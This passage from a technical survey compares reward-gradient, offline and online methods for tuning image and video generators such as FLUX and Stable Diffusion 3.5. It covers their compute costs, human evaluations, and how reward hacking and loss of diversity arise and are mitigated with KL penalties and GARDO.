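| Direct-Align alone | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
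| Direct-Align with SRPO | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

People rated FLUX slightly worse after training with Direct-Align alone, as they did with most of the other methods. Almost all of the improvement came from the changed reward, so these ratings are strong evidence for SRPO but little evidence for sending gradients to early steps. They do support training away from the last steps in one respect. Annotators judged images over-smooth or oversaturated more often when Shen and colleagues trained Direct-Align only on the cleanest quarter of the noise levels than when they trained it only on the noisiest quarter.

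Direct-Align doesn't need a rollout either, because the clean image can come from any source. Shen and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs and reported a further gain in realism, but supported this only with sample images. This version combines reward gradients with a fixed dataset, which is otherwise done mainly in robot control.

### LeapAlign: two leaps across the rollout

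Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, wanted to keep part of what DRTune throws away. They run an ordinary rollout without gradients and pick two random times from it, $k$ and $j$, with $k$ the noisier. The network then makes two long leaps, from $k$ to $j$ and from $j$ to the finished image:

$$\hat x_j=x_k-(k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k),\qquad \hat x_0=x_j-j\,v_\theta(x_j)$$

A leap that long lands some way from where the real rollout went. LeapAlign therefore swaps in the real latent's values while keeping the leap's gradient, by writing $x_j=\hat x_j+\mathrm{sg}(x_j-\hat x_j)$, and does the same for $x_0$. The reward model scores the real finished image, and the gradient goes back along the two leaps. Let $G_k$ and $G_j$ be the derivatives of the network's two predictions with respect to its weights, and let $H_j$ be the Jacobian of the prediction at $j$ with respect to the latent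 $x_j$. The finished image then depends on the weights through

$$\nabla_\theta\,x_0=-(k-j)\,G_k-j\,G_j+\alpha\,j\,(k-j)\,H_j\,G_k$$

DRTune keeps terms like the first two. The third term captures how the network later responds to the earlier change, and it contains one Jacobian instead of the dozens in a full gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this term could still be too large, so they multiply it by $\alpha=0.3$. They also give less weight to rollouts whose leaps land far from the real latents.

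Tuning FLUX.1-dev with LeapAlign on HPSv2.1 for 300 updates on 16 GPUs raised the score from 0.308 to 0.409, compared with 0.388 for the paper's version of DRTune and 0.385 for ReFL. Without the third term ($\alpha=0$), LeapAlign still reached 0.406, so the term accounts for about an eighth of the lead over DRTune. Most of the rest presumably comes from scoring the real image and from the weighting. Adding a third leap used more memory and didn't help.

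Early steps seemed to matter for layout. Using prompts about objects, counts and positions, Liang and colleagues got a GenEval score of 0.742, compared with 0.710 for DRTune, the best of the earlier gradient methods. Choosing $k$ and $j$ from the whole rollout also gave a better GenEval score than choosing them from its cleaner half.

### FlowBP: a sparse backward path

LeapAlign's weak point is the gap between a leap's predicted endpoint and the point the rollout actually reached. The reward gradient is computed at the real image but backpropagated through the estimate $\hat x_0$, so it may point in the wrong direction when the two are far apart. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (June 2026) shows a LeapAlign run in which the gap suddenly widened and the reward collapsed during the same stretch of training, although the timing in a single run doesn't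 prove that the gap caused the collapse. LeapAlign can also train well. In the same paper, it finished at 0.406 on FLUX.1-dev, close to Liang and colleagues' own result.

The paper's proposed framework, FlowBP, removes the gap by replaying the rollout instead of leaping over it. The sampler first generates an image without gradients and saves the latent and the predicted direction at each of the 25 steps. The finished image is then the starting noise minus the sum of all the saved directions, each multiplied by its step size:

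$$x_0=x_T-\sum_{i=1}^{25}h_i\,v_i$$

FlowBP-Sparse, the simplest version, picks three or four of the 25 steps and runs the network on them again with gradients. The other directions stay as saved constants. Since the repeated calls give the same values as before, the sum still equals the real image exactly. Memory use depends on the number of active steps, not the length of the rollout. The inputs are detached, so there are no Jacobians to multiply.

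FlowBP-Bridge adds back one scaled Jacobian of the kind LeapAlign uses. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps the two leaps but makes each more accurate by fitting a curve through several directions along the way instead of relying on one.

The experiments trained three generators on HPSv2.1. PickScore played no part in training, so it gives some check on whether the gains carry over.

| Method | SD3.5-M: HPSv2.1 | PickScore | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv2.1 | PickScore | FLUX.2-Klein: HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
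|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 22.50 | 0.302 | 22.59 | 0.287 | 22.32 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 23.40 | 0.393 | 23.69 | 0.427 | 23.60 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 23.35 | 0.390 | 23.63 | 0.423 | 23.63 |
| DRTune | 0.387 | 23.29 | 0.392 | 23.67 | 0.412 | 23.57 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 23.31 | 0.406 | 23.62 | 0.425 | 23.49 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 23.41 | 0.408 | 23.75 | 0.438 | 23.84 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 23.41 | 0.412 | 23.80 | 0.439 | 23.77 |
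| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 23.50 | 0.413 | 23.78 | 0.432 | 23.69 |

A FlowBP version has the best score in every column, as well as on ImageReward and UnifiedReward's rating of image quality. The only exception is UnifiedReward's rating of how well the image matches the prompt on FLUX.2-Klein, where LeapAlign scores highest.

The differences between these methods are small compared with the gain each one achieves. ReFL, the oldest, sends its gradient through a single late step and still gets between 82% and 92% of the best HPSv2.1 gain on each generator. It also beats LeapAlign on PickScore on all three generators. The FlowBP versions had a tuning advantage because their settings varied between generators, while each older method kept the same settings throughout. All the scores are automatic, and no people were asked which images they preferred.

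Scoring the replayed final image instead of a one-step estimate improved the FLUX.1-dev results of both ReFL and DRTune on all five measures. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune.

The case for training the early steps looks weaker here than in Liang and colleagues' paper. DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, yet it scored 68.3 on GenEval, ahead of LeapAlign (67.4) and DRTune (66.8). FlowBP-Lagrange scored higher, at 69.9. The training prompts may explain the difference between the papers, because these runs used general prompts, while Liang and colleagues used prompts about layout.

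FlowBP mostly trains late steps. It picks its active steps at random, with a probability that rises steeply towards the clean end of the rollout. In the FLUX.1-dev settings for FlowBP-Sparse, only about 4% of the active steps fall in the noisier half, compared with about 15% on the other two generators. After three years of work on long gradients, one of the best-scoring methods still trains mostly near the end of the rollout, as Clark and colleagues had recommended.

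### The costs that remain

Memory that grows with the length of the rollout is no longer a good objection to back-propagation. Checkpointing had dealt with it by 2023, and later methods avoid it by differentiating only a few steps. A developer still has to fit the activations for those steps in memory, for a network of perhaps 12 billion weights, and LeapAlign and FlowBP each used 16 GPUs for FLUX.1-dev. Offline training of the same network also stores activations, but only for one step. Back-propagation now needs extra memory mainly for the additional active steps, the reward model and the decoder, while DPO needs extra memory for its frozen reference model.

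Researchers have learned to avoid exploding gradients by using approximate ones. DRTune and FlowBP-Sparse drop the gradient terms that capture how the network's later outputs respond to changes in earlier steps, while LeapAlign keeps one such term at reduced strength. LeapAlign's third term has only a small effect, which suggests that the approximation loses little for rewards like HPSv2.1, but nobody has shown this for rewards that depend on how early and late steps work together.

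Back-propagation still requires a full rollout for each image. FlowBP-Sparse with three active steps needs 25 model calls to generate an image and the equivalent of nine more to train on it, 34 in all. Reward-weighted regression needs the equivalent of three calls to train on an image, and Diffusion-DPO needs four because it also uses a reference model. The fixed set used by these offline methods also has to be generated, but only once. If training goes over each image 65 times, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a 25-step rollout adds less than half a call to each visit. An offline update therefore uses roughly a tenth of the compute per image, so back-propagation has to produce enough extra improvement from each image to make up the difference.

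## Speed and quality in head-to-head tests

Back-propagation takes about ten times as much computation per image as an offline update, so it has to improve the model much more per image to train as quickly. Researchers have compared the methods directly since 2023, but few of their tests include offline methods, back-propagation and online policy gradients together.

| Test | Generator | Offline | Online policy gradient | Back-propagation |
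|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Filtering, reward weighting | None | ReFL |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO | AlignProp, ReFL |
| Clark and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | DDPO | DRaFT, ReFL |
| Xue and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DPO | DDPO, DanceGRPO | ReFL |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Imitation, reward weighting, DPO | Flow-GRPO | None |
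| Wang and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | DPO, GDRO | Flow-GRPO | None |
| Shen and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | None | DanceGRPO | ReFL, DRaFT-LV, Direct-Align |

Only the tests by Prabhudesai and by Xue have an entry in every column, and both use early versions of Stable Diffusion. The tests on newer generators compare policy gradients with either offline methods or back-propagation, but not both.

### ReFL against filtering and reward weighting

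Xu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and with three methods that select or weight images, using ImageReward as the reward model for all four. For reward weighting, they generated ten images for each of 2,000 prompts. For filtering, they took 10,000 good and 10,000 bad images from DiffusionDB and tagged the bad ones "Weird image." For both of these methods, they also trained on 20,000 real images. For RAFT, they generated 100,000 images in each round and trained on the best tenth. People then ranked the models' images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones.

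| Method | Win rate against the original model, user prompts | Win rate against the original model, difficult prompts | ReFL's win rate against this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% | – |
| Filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% | 52% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% | 67% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% | 60% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% | 85% |

ReFL did best, but its lead over filtering is small. With one comparison for each of the 466 prompts, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about two points, so 52% is hardly evidence of a difference. The gap looks wider on the 90 difficult prompts, but win rates vary more by chance in a sample that small.

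Reward weighting made the model worse than it was before training, but this test used a weak version of the method. ImageReward's scores roughly follow a bell curve, and Xu and colleagues turned them into weights by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. If the extreme scores lie four standard deviations from the average, a generator that matched these weights perfectly would gain only a quarter of a standard deviation in reward. With exponential weights at $\beta=1$, it would gain a full standard deviation. The model also saw each image only once, compared with about 65 times in Lee and colleagues' original experiment.

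Mild weights and short training would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it got worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the bad images, which had positive weights, so the model still learned from them. They also point out that reward weighting and RAFT had earlier succeeded on prompts simpler than those real users write.

In a separate evaluation, the untuned model generated 64 images per prompt, and the one with the highest ImageReward score was kept. These images beat the model's ordinary output 73% of the time, compared with 58% for images from the ReFL-tuned model. Selecting images by ImageReward score therefore gave better results than training the generator with ReFL.

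### AlignProp and DRaFT against DDPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with reward-weighted regression and DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one set of models on an aesthetic score, with animal names as prompts, and another on HPSv2. The table gives the average reward after 100 epochs.

| Method | HPSv2: training prompts | HPSv2: new prompts | Aesthetic: training animals | Aesthetic: new animals |
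|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.74 | 2.86 | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 2.81 | 2.91 | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 2.87 | 2.93 | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 3.30 | 3.32 | 8.94 | 8.71 |

On the HPSv2 training prompts, AlignProp gained 0.56, eight times as much as reward-weighted regression and about four times as much as DDPO. On new prompts, DDPO scored only 0.02 higher than reward-weighted regression.

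The speed comparison covers only AlignProp and DDPO. On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this a 25-fold speed-up, although their times imply nearly 29. But a score of 2.8 is only 0.06 above the original model's, about a tenth of AlignProp's eventual gain. Reward-weighted regression finished at 2.81, but Prabhudesai and colleagues don't report a time for that run, which would have allowed a direct speed comparison with the offline family.

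Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared images from the HPSv2 models, giving 500 responses to each question. They preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's 71% of the time and to DDPO's 82% of the time. For match to the prompt, they chose AlignProp over ReFL 65% of the time and over DDPO 64% of the time. AlignProp beat the untuned model on quality 79% of the time, slightly less often than it beat DDPO, so DDPO probably did little to improve image quality. The workers did not compare images from reward-weighted regression.

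Clark and colleagues report a larger speed-up, with DRaFT raising the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on prompts that each named one of 45 animals. They measured speed by the number of images scored rather than by hours, and DDPO needed 50,000 images to reach a score of 7.4. They got DDPO's scores from its developers, who reran the experiment because a bug had affected their published results.

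The gap would probably be wider if the comparison counted computation. DDPO trains on all 50 denoising steps, which takes the equivalent of about 200 network calls per image, compared with 52 for DRaFT-1. But the speed test didn't include an offline method. With longer training, the models also collapsed to producing very similar images, so a model can reach a high aesthetic score quickly without becoming more useful.

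### Tests on newer generators

Shen and colleagues compared back-propagation with an online policy gradient on FLUX.1-dev. They trained every method on HPSv2.1, so the other scores are a partly independent check.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent for aesthetics | Rated excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
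| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align with SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same HPSv2.1 score, but DanceGRPO used 20 to 30 times as many GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues also saw the images change within 30 updates with reward gradients, but only after more than 100 with GRPO. People gave images from all three methods fewer top ratings than images from the original model, so reward gradients raised the score faster but showed no sign of producing better images.

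The runs also seem to have trained the generator only lightly. ReFL gained 0.009 on HPSv2.1, about a tenth of the 0.091 it gained on the same generator in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV and used the official settings for DanceGRPO. With longer or better-tuned runs, the ratio of training times could be quite different.

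Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for offline methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They gave every method groups of 24 images per prompt and changed only how the model learned from them. One method imitated the best image in each group, another weighted the images by reward, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a pair. Flow-GRPO beat them all on PickScore and GenEval. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO, and reward weighting didn't improve during training.

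In the offline versions, the original model generated new images at every step. These methods therefore spent compute on constant generation without learning from the tuned model's own images. The test measures how much each method learns from a group of images, but not the compute saved by using a fixed set. The loss function also matters a good deal, since GDRO later matched Flow-GRPO's scores offline in less training time.

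Separate papers allow a rough comparison of back-propagation and offline training on FLUX.1-dev. PNAPO, an offline method, trained on pairs labelled by HPSv2.1 and reached a median HPSv2.1 score of 0.317 in 35 GPU-hours. ReFL, which back-propagates the reward, reached an average of 0.393 in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. The prompts and settings differ, and the untuned model's score varies from 0.274 to 0.308 between papers. That spread is less than half the 0.076 gap between PNAPO and ReFL, so the different prompts and settings probably don't explain the whole gap.

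### Weak rivals and misleading scores

DDPO is the baseline in the best-known speed claims, but newer policy-gradient methods perform much better. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, DDPO raised the HPSv2.1 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.175 to 0.225, while GRPO reached 0.360 with the same number of images. DDPO's training diverged when the reward was GenEval or text rendering. However, DDPO used settings from DanceGRPO and might have done better with its own.

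Even DDPO can train much faster than it did in the original comparisons. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) skipped the earliest and latest denoising steps during training, which cut DDPO's time to reach an aesthetic score of 7 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 12.3 to 5.2 hours.

Flow-GRPO generates its training images in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* lists a later online method, Advantage Weighted Matching, as 8 to 24 times faster than Flow-GRPO at similar scores. Some of Flow-GRPO's slowness also comes from its official code. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports large overheads in that code and estimates how fast Flow-GRPO would be without them. A method that is 30 times faster than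 one online method could therefore be barely faster than another.

Measuring the time to reach a given score has another weakness, because two models with the same score can produce very different images. Yan and colleagues also tested TDPO, which reached an aesthetic score of 7 in 9.5 hours, faster than standard DDPO. But at that score its images averaged −0.47 on ImageReward, compared with 0.97 for DDPO's. In both AlignProp's reward table and DRaFT's speed test, the models are scored with the reward they were trained on, so neither would reveal such a difference.

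Adding other automatic scorers helps, but is not always enough. In Shen and colleagues' test, PickScore and ImageReward rose for ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO even though people gave their images fewer top ratings. SRPO did not change the HPSv2.1 score, but people rated its images excellent more than five times as often as the original model's.

Guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect at each denoising step, can also distort comparisons. *FlowCPO* (2026), which tests offline methods over five runs each, gives the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium an HPSv2.1 score of 0.204 without guidance and 0.284 with a moderate amount. This gain of 0.080 is not far short of the 0.099 that ReFL training added to the same generator in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* switched guidance off for every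 model. DDPO's score of 0.225 in that paper is a clear improvement for a model without guidance, but it is lower than the 0.284 that the untuned model scored with guidance in *FlowCPO*.

### The cost of offline data

The reported training time of an offline method usually leaves out the work of making and labelling its dataset. A rough count of network calls in Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can matter. It counts a backward pass as two calls and ignores guidance and scoring.

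| Method | Calls to generate images | Calls to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 680,000 | 120,000 | 800,000 |
| Reward weighting | 800,000 | 120,000 | 920,000 |
| Filtering | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

The figures for ReFL are based on 20,000 rollouts that stop after 35 steps on average, and those for reward weighting on 20,000 images at 40 steps each. With a single pass through the data, reward weighting takes slightly more compute than ReFL. Filtering takes about a seventh as much because it used images that other people had already generated. RAFT needed about four million generation calls per round, five times ReFL's total.

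Reward weighting compares better with ReFL when a developer tries several settings, because every run can use the same images. Trying five settings would take 1.4 million calls in total with reward weighting and 4 million with ReFL.

Offline training on a large dataset can be slow even when each update takes little compute. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Diffusion-DPO took 204.8 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wu and colleagues gave each method 8 GPU-hours when they compared DRTune with other back-propagation methods. The two studies used different hardware and objectives, so the ratio of these figures doesn't measure relative speed.

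GPU-hours don't include the time people spend labeling images. Pick-a-Pic is free to download, but people had to make each of its 851,293 usable choices. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* describes an alternative that uses neither a reward model nor a fixed dataset. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images in about four hours, while the model trained on the choices over 50 rounds. At that pace, judging as many pairs as Pick-a-Pic contains would take more than 1,000 hours. The published results of this trial are sample images, so it isn't clear how many older pairs the 3,200 new ones could replace.

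The total should also include the work of building the reward model, though methods in both families often need one. ReFL, filtering and reward weighting all relied on ImageReward, which took two months of annotation. DPO can avoid this work by training directly on human choices, unless a reward model labels its pairs.

### Speed claims against offline methods

The 25-fold speed-up for AlignProp and the 200-fold speed-up for DRaFT are relative to DDPO, not to offline training. DDPO spends most of its time on rollouts and on training through every denoising step. Offline methods avoid both once they have their images, so a method can be far faster than DDPO and still be slower than reward-weighted regression.

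In the tests so far, back-propagation has raised differentiable rewards further than offline methods have. AlignProp had a large lead over reward-weighted regression on both rewards, and the lead held on new prompts. In Xue and colleagues' test, ReFL raised HPSv2.1 substantially, while DPO barely improved on the original model. Back-propagation is the faster choice for a developer who wants a very high score on such a reward, because these offline runs never reached one.

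Offline training may well be quicker when a smaller improvement is enough. In Xu and colleagues' human evaluation, filtering used about a seventh of ReFL's computation and came within four percentage points of its win rate against the original model on user prompts. That advantage depended on already having a large collection of suitable images.

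## Reward hacking and loss of diversity

Training can raise a reward score quickly without improving the images, and if it continues long enough, it usually makes them worse. The generator learns to produce more of the features that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. It often loses diversity too, because it settles on the few kinds of picture that score best. Both offline reinforcement learning and direct reward back-propagation have these problems. The choice between them depends on whether one produces worse images at the same reward or only reaches the bad images sooner.

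### What hacking looks like

The symptoms of reward hacking depend on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used online reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images one token at a time. When the reward was HPS, the model produced vivid backgrounds and then unrealistic, oversaturated pictures. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a vision-language model's rating of how well the image matched the prompt, the model produced simple, less varied scenes built around the requested objects. Training on HPS also made the images less accurate in their objects and their match to the prompt, while training on either of the other rewards made them less visually appealing.

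*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* similarly reports that diffusion models fail in different ways depending on the reward. Preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. Training on GenEval alone produced the right objects but with simplified or missing backgrounds, sometimes very early in training. GenEval checks only the requested objects, so a detailed forest behind a dog does not increase the reward.

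Some faults appeared under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as containing such a fault. Counting ties as half, the clean image scored higher in 53% of pairs under HPS, 68% under ImageReward and 42% under an aesthetic score. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If a reward barely changes when a fault appears, training on it does little to prevent that fault.

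Generators lose diversity because, without a KL penalty, the average reward is highest when they always produce the single best-scoring image for a prompt. Some rewards, such as the aesthetic score, don't depend on the prompt, so the same image can score highest for every prompt.

### Why a reward gradient finds errors quickly

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's output. Attackers usually find these alterations by following the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. Reward back-propagation similarly follows the reward model's gradient, but it changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels of one image.

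The number of pixels makes the gradient very powerful. For a small change to the image of length $\rho$, the largest possible rise in reward is about

$$\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(c,x)\|$$

and the change that achieves it points along the gradient. A random change of the same length typically moves the reward by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, and it lowers the reward as often as it raises it. For a 512 by 512 colour image, a change along the gradient is nearly 900 times as effective as a typical random one. Many invisible changes can add up to a large gain in score.

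A policy gradient has to find such a direction by trial and error, and offline training can use only what the stored images show. However, a generator can't adjust its weights for each image as an adversarial attacker adjusts pixels, so it mostly learns tricks that work on many images. Some of these, such as saturated colour, are so obvious that any method can find them. The reward gradient probably helps most in exploiting subtler errors in the reward model.

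Kim and Sim call a reward model "sharp" around an image if a small change can lower the score a lot. They measured the average drop,

$$S=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\Big]\approx\rho\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2. Higher sharpness went with lower scores from two models that played no part in training, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the adversarial explanation, but many things change steadily during training and would correlate with falling quality too.

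### Evidence from back-propagation

In the most dramatic case, AlignProp collapsed to one image for all prompts within two epochs of full back-propagation. This looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit, because it happened even with HPSv2. That reward takes the prompt into account, so repeating one image is a poor way to maximise it. The collapse probably came from back-propagating gradients through the whole sampling chain.

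The loss of diversity in Clark and colleagues' DRaFT models is easier to explain as reward hacking. It appeared during long training on the aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt, so the models could lose diversity while still maximizing the reward.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) has the most useful training curves because it compares several rewards on the same video generator, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. One run used PickScore, and another used VideoAlign, a reward model trained on people's judgements of videos. A third used a frozen vision-language model's answer to a single yes-or-no question about whether the video matched the prompt. The paper's own method uses many questions about whether the video matches the prompt, is physically plausible and looks good, and trains the generator to make the frozen model more likely to give a set of reference answers with explanations.

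The researchers tracked each run on VBench-2.0, a broad set of automatic tests for video. The PickScore run deteriorated early and fell far below the original model. The VideoAlign and single-question runs improved and then declined. The many-question run stayed above the original model throughout the plotted period, but the paper reports it too collapses after about 3,000 steps.

| Training of Wan2.1 | Signal | Best overall score | Diversity |
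|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | Reward gradient | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | Reward gradient | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| One question | Reward gradient | 53.70 | – |
| Many questions | Reward gradient | 55.38 | 64.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | Scores, online | 50.64 | – |
| Flow-DPO | Pairs, offline | 50.27 | – |

All four gradient-based runs started from the same generator, but diversity halved with one reward and rose with another. The choice of reward therefore strongly affected diversity within this one family of methods.

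Part of the explanation may be that the many-question reward focuses more of its gradient on defects. The researchers added blur, noise or a frozen frame to about 10% of a video's volume and measured how much of the gradient fell there. The share was 25% for the many-question reward and 13% for a version without the explanations. More precise feedback puts less pressure on the generator to change parts of the video that were fine.

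The gain for viewers was modest. Sixteen annotators compared videos for 200 prompts and found that the tuned model matched the prompt better 29% of the time and the original model 17% of the time, with ties in the other 54%.

### Offline and score-based training also hack

Flow-DPO ranked below the original model in the same table, even though it trained offline on human preferences and the researchers reported its best checkpoint. Its creativity score fell from 53.8 to 46.8, while its physics score rose from 48.4 to 54.8. These results aren't clear evidence of reward hacking, because the paper doesn't show whether Flow-DPO's training objective kept improving as the videos got worse.

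In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tuned SDXL at six values of the KL penalty weight $\beta$ between 500 and 10,000. They describe the model with the weakest penalty, $\beta=500$, as reward-hacked. These runs were probably offline, since the researchers give Diffusion-DPO as an example of the training method and values of $\beta$ in the thousands are typical of that loss.

The label doesn't quite fit the scores, though, because the model at $\beta=500$ scored lower than the one at $\beta=2000$ on PickScore (0.2273 against 0.2313), HPS (0.2869 against 0.2921) and CLIP (0.3628 against 0.3752). None of these rewards was being exploited, so "over-tuned" would be a better description. If the method was Diffusion-DPO, the score that rose would be the implicit reward. The gap in that reward between preferred and rejected images can keep growing while the generator gets worse at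 producing both.

GDRO gives clearer evidence of offline hacking, because its corrected score starts to fall if training goes on long enough.

Online methods can hack the reward severely even when they use only its scores and not its gradient. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the evaluation scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to hacking because they have access to the gradient, but their experiments used only scores and couldn't test it.

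### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. With it, the ideal tuned generator produces two images $a$ and $b$ in the ratio

$$\frac{p^*(a|c)}{p^*(b|c)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b|c)}\;e^{(r(c,a)-r(c,b))/\beta}$$

If two images have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. The penalty therefore prevents changes that don't increase the reward. The penalty is the same whether a higher reward reflects a better image or a mistake by the reward model.

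Suppose the reference model produces a flawed image once for every 1,000 good ones, and the reward model scores the flawed image 1 point higher. At $\beta=0.2$, the ideal tuned generator makes one flawed image for about every seven good ones. Halving the penalty weight to $\beta=0.1$ raises this to 22 flawed images for every good one, so a modest change in the penalty can make a rare exploit the most common output.

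*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that the penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but that images from runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards. It concludes that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. If so, a developer who adds a penalty and then trains longer to recover the lost reward will also get the hacking back. Comparing runs after the same number of steps would also make the penalty look more effective than it is, because the penalised run will not have optimised the reward as far.

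This finding is important, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper reports it briefly and qualitatively, without figures or the penalty strengths. The runs used PPO, an online policy-gradient method, so the result may not apply to back-propagation or offline training.

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments suggest the opposite, because models trained with and without a penalty reached the same GenEval score, but only the penalised one kept its image quality. Both papers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the generator doesn't explain the disagreement. It might be explained by the strength of the penalty or by guidance, which the PPO runs didn't use.

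The ratio formula suggests how both results could be right. If a background becomes noisy because it doesn't affect the object detector's score, a penalty should prevent the noise. But if the background disappears because that helps the detector find the objects, the change increases the reward and will return as the score rises. The main kind of damage could differ between training set-ups.

### Penalising only suspicious images

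*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalising every image is wasteful because the reward model scores most of them correctly. Its method applies the KL penalty only to the images whose rewards look least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch.

To find these, GARDO ranks the images in a batch by the training reward and by two other models, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. With $w$ as the share of the batch that an image beats, the uncertainty is

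$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\tfrac12\Big[w\big(r_{\text{aes}}(x)\big)+w\big(r_{\text{IR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

An image might beat 95% of the batch on text rendering but only 10% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty would then be 0.80, and it would probably receive the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. To preserve diversity, it multiplies an image's advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a good image that nearly duplicates another has little influence. It does this only for above-average images, so bad images get no bonus for being unusual.

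He et al. also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives two images scoring 0.500 and 0.501 the same advantages as two scoring 0 and 1, which turns noise in the reward model into a strong training signal.

The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 and PickScore played no part in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
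|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| The same, with a penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality and diversity but lowered the GenEval score by 13 points. That run had a much lower reward than the others, so it is unclear from the table whether its images were better because of the penalty or because it had optimised the reward less.

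GARDO allows a fairer comparison. At a GenEval score of 0.95, its images were much better and more varied than plain GRPO's, so runs with equal reward can differ in quality and diversity. The claim that an ordinary KL penalty only delays hacking could still be true, because GARDO also uses information from two extra reward models. GARDO's HPSv3 score was still below the original model's.

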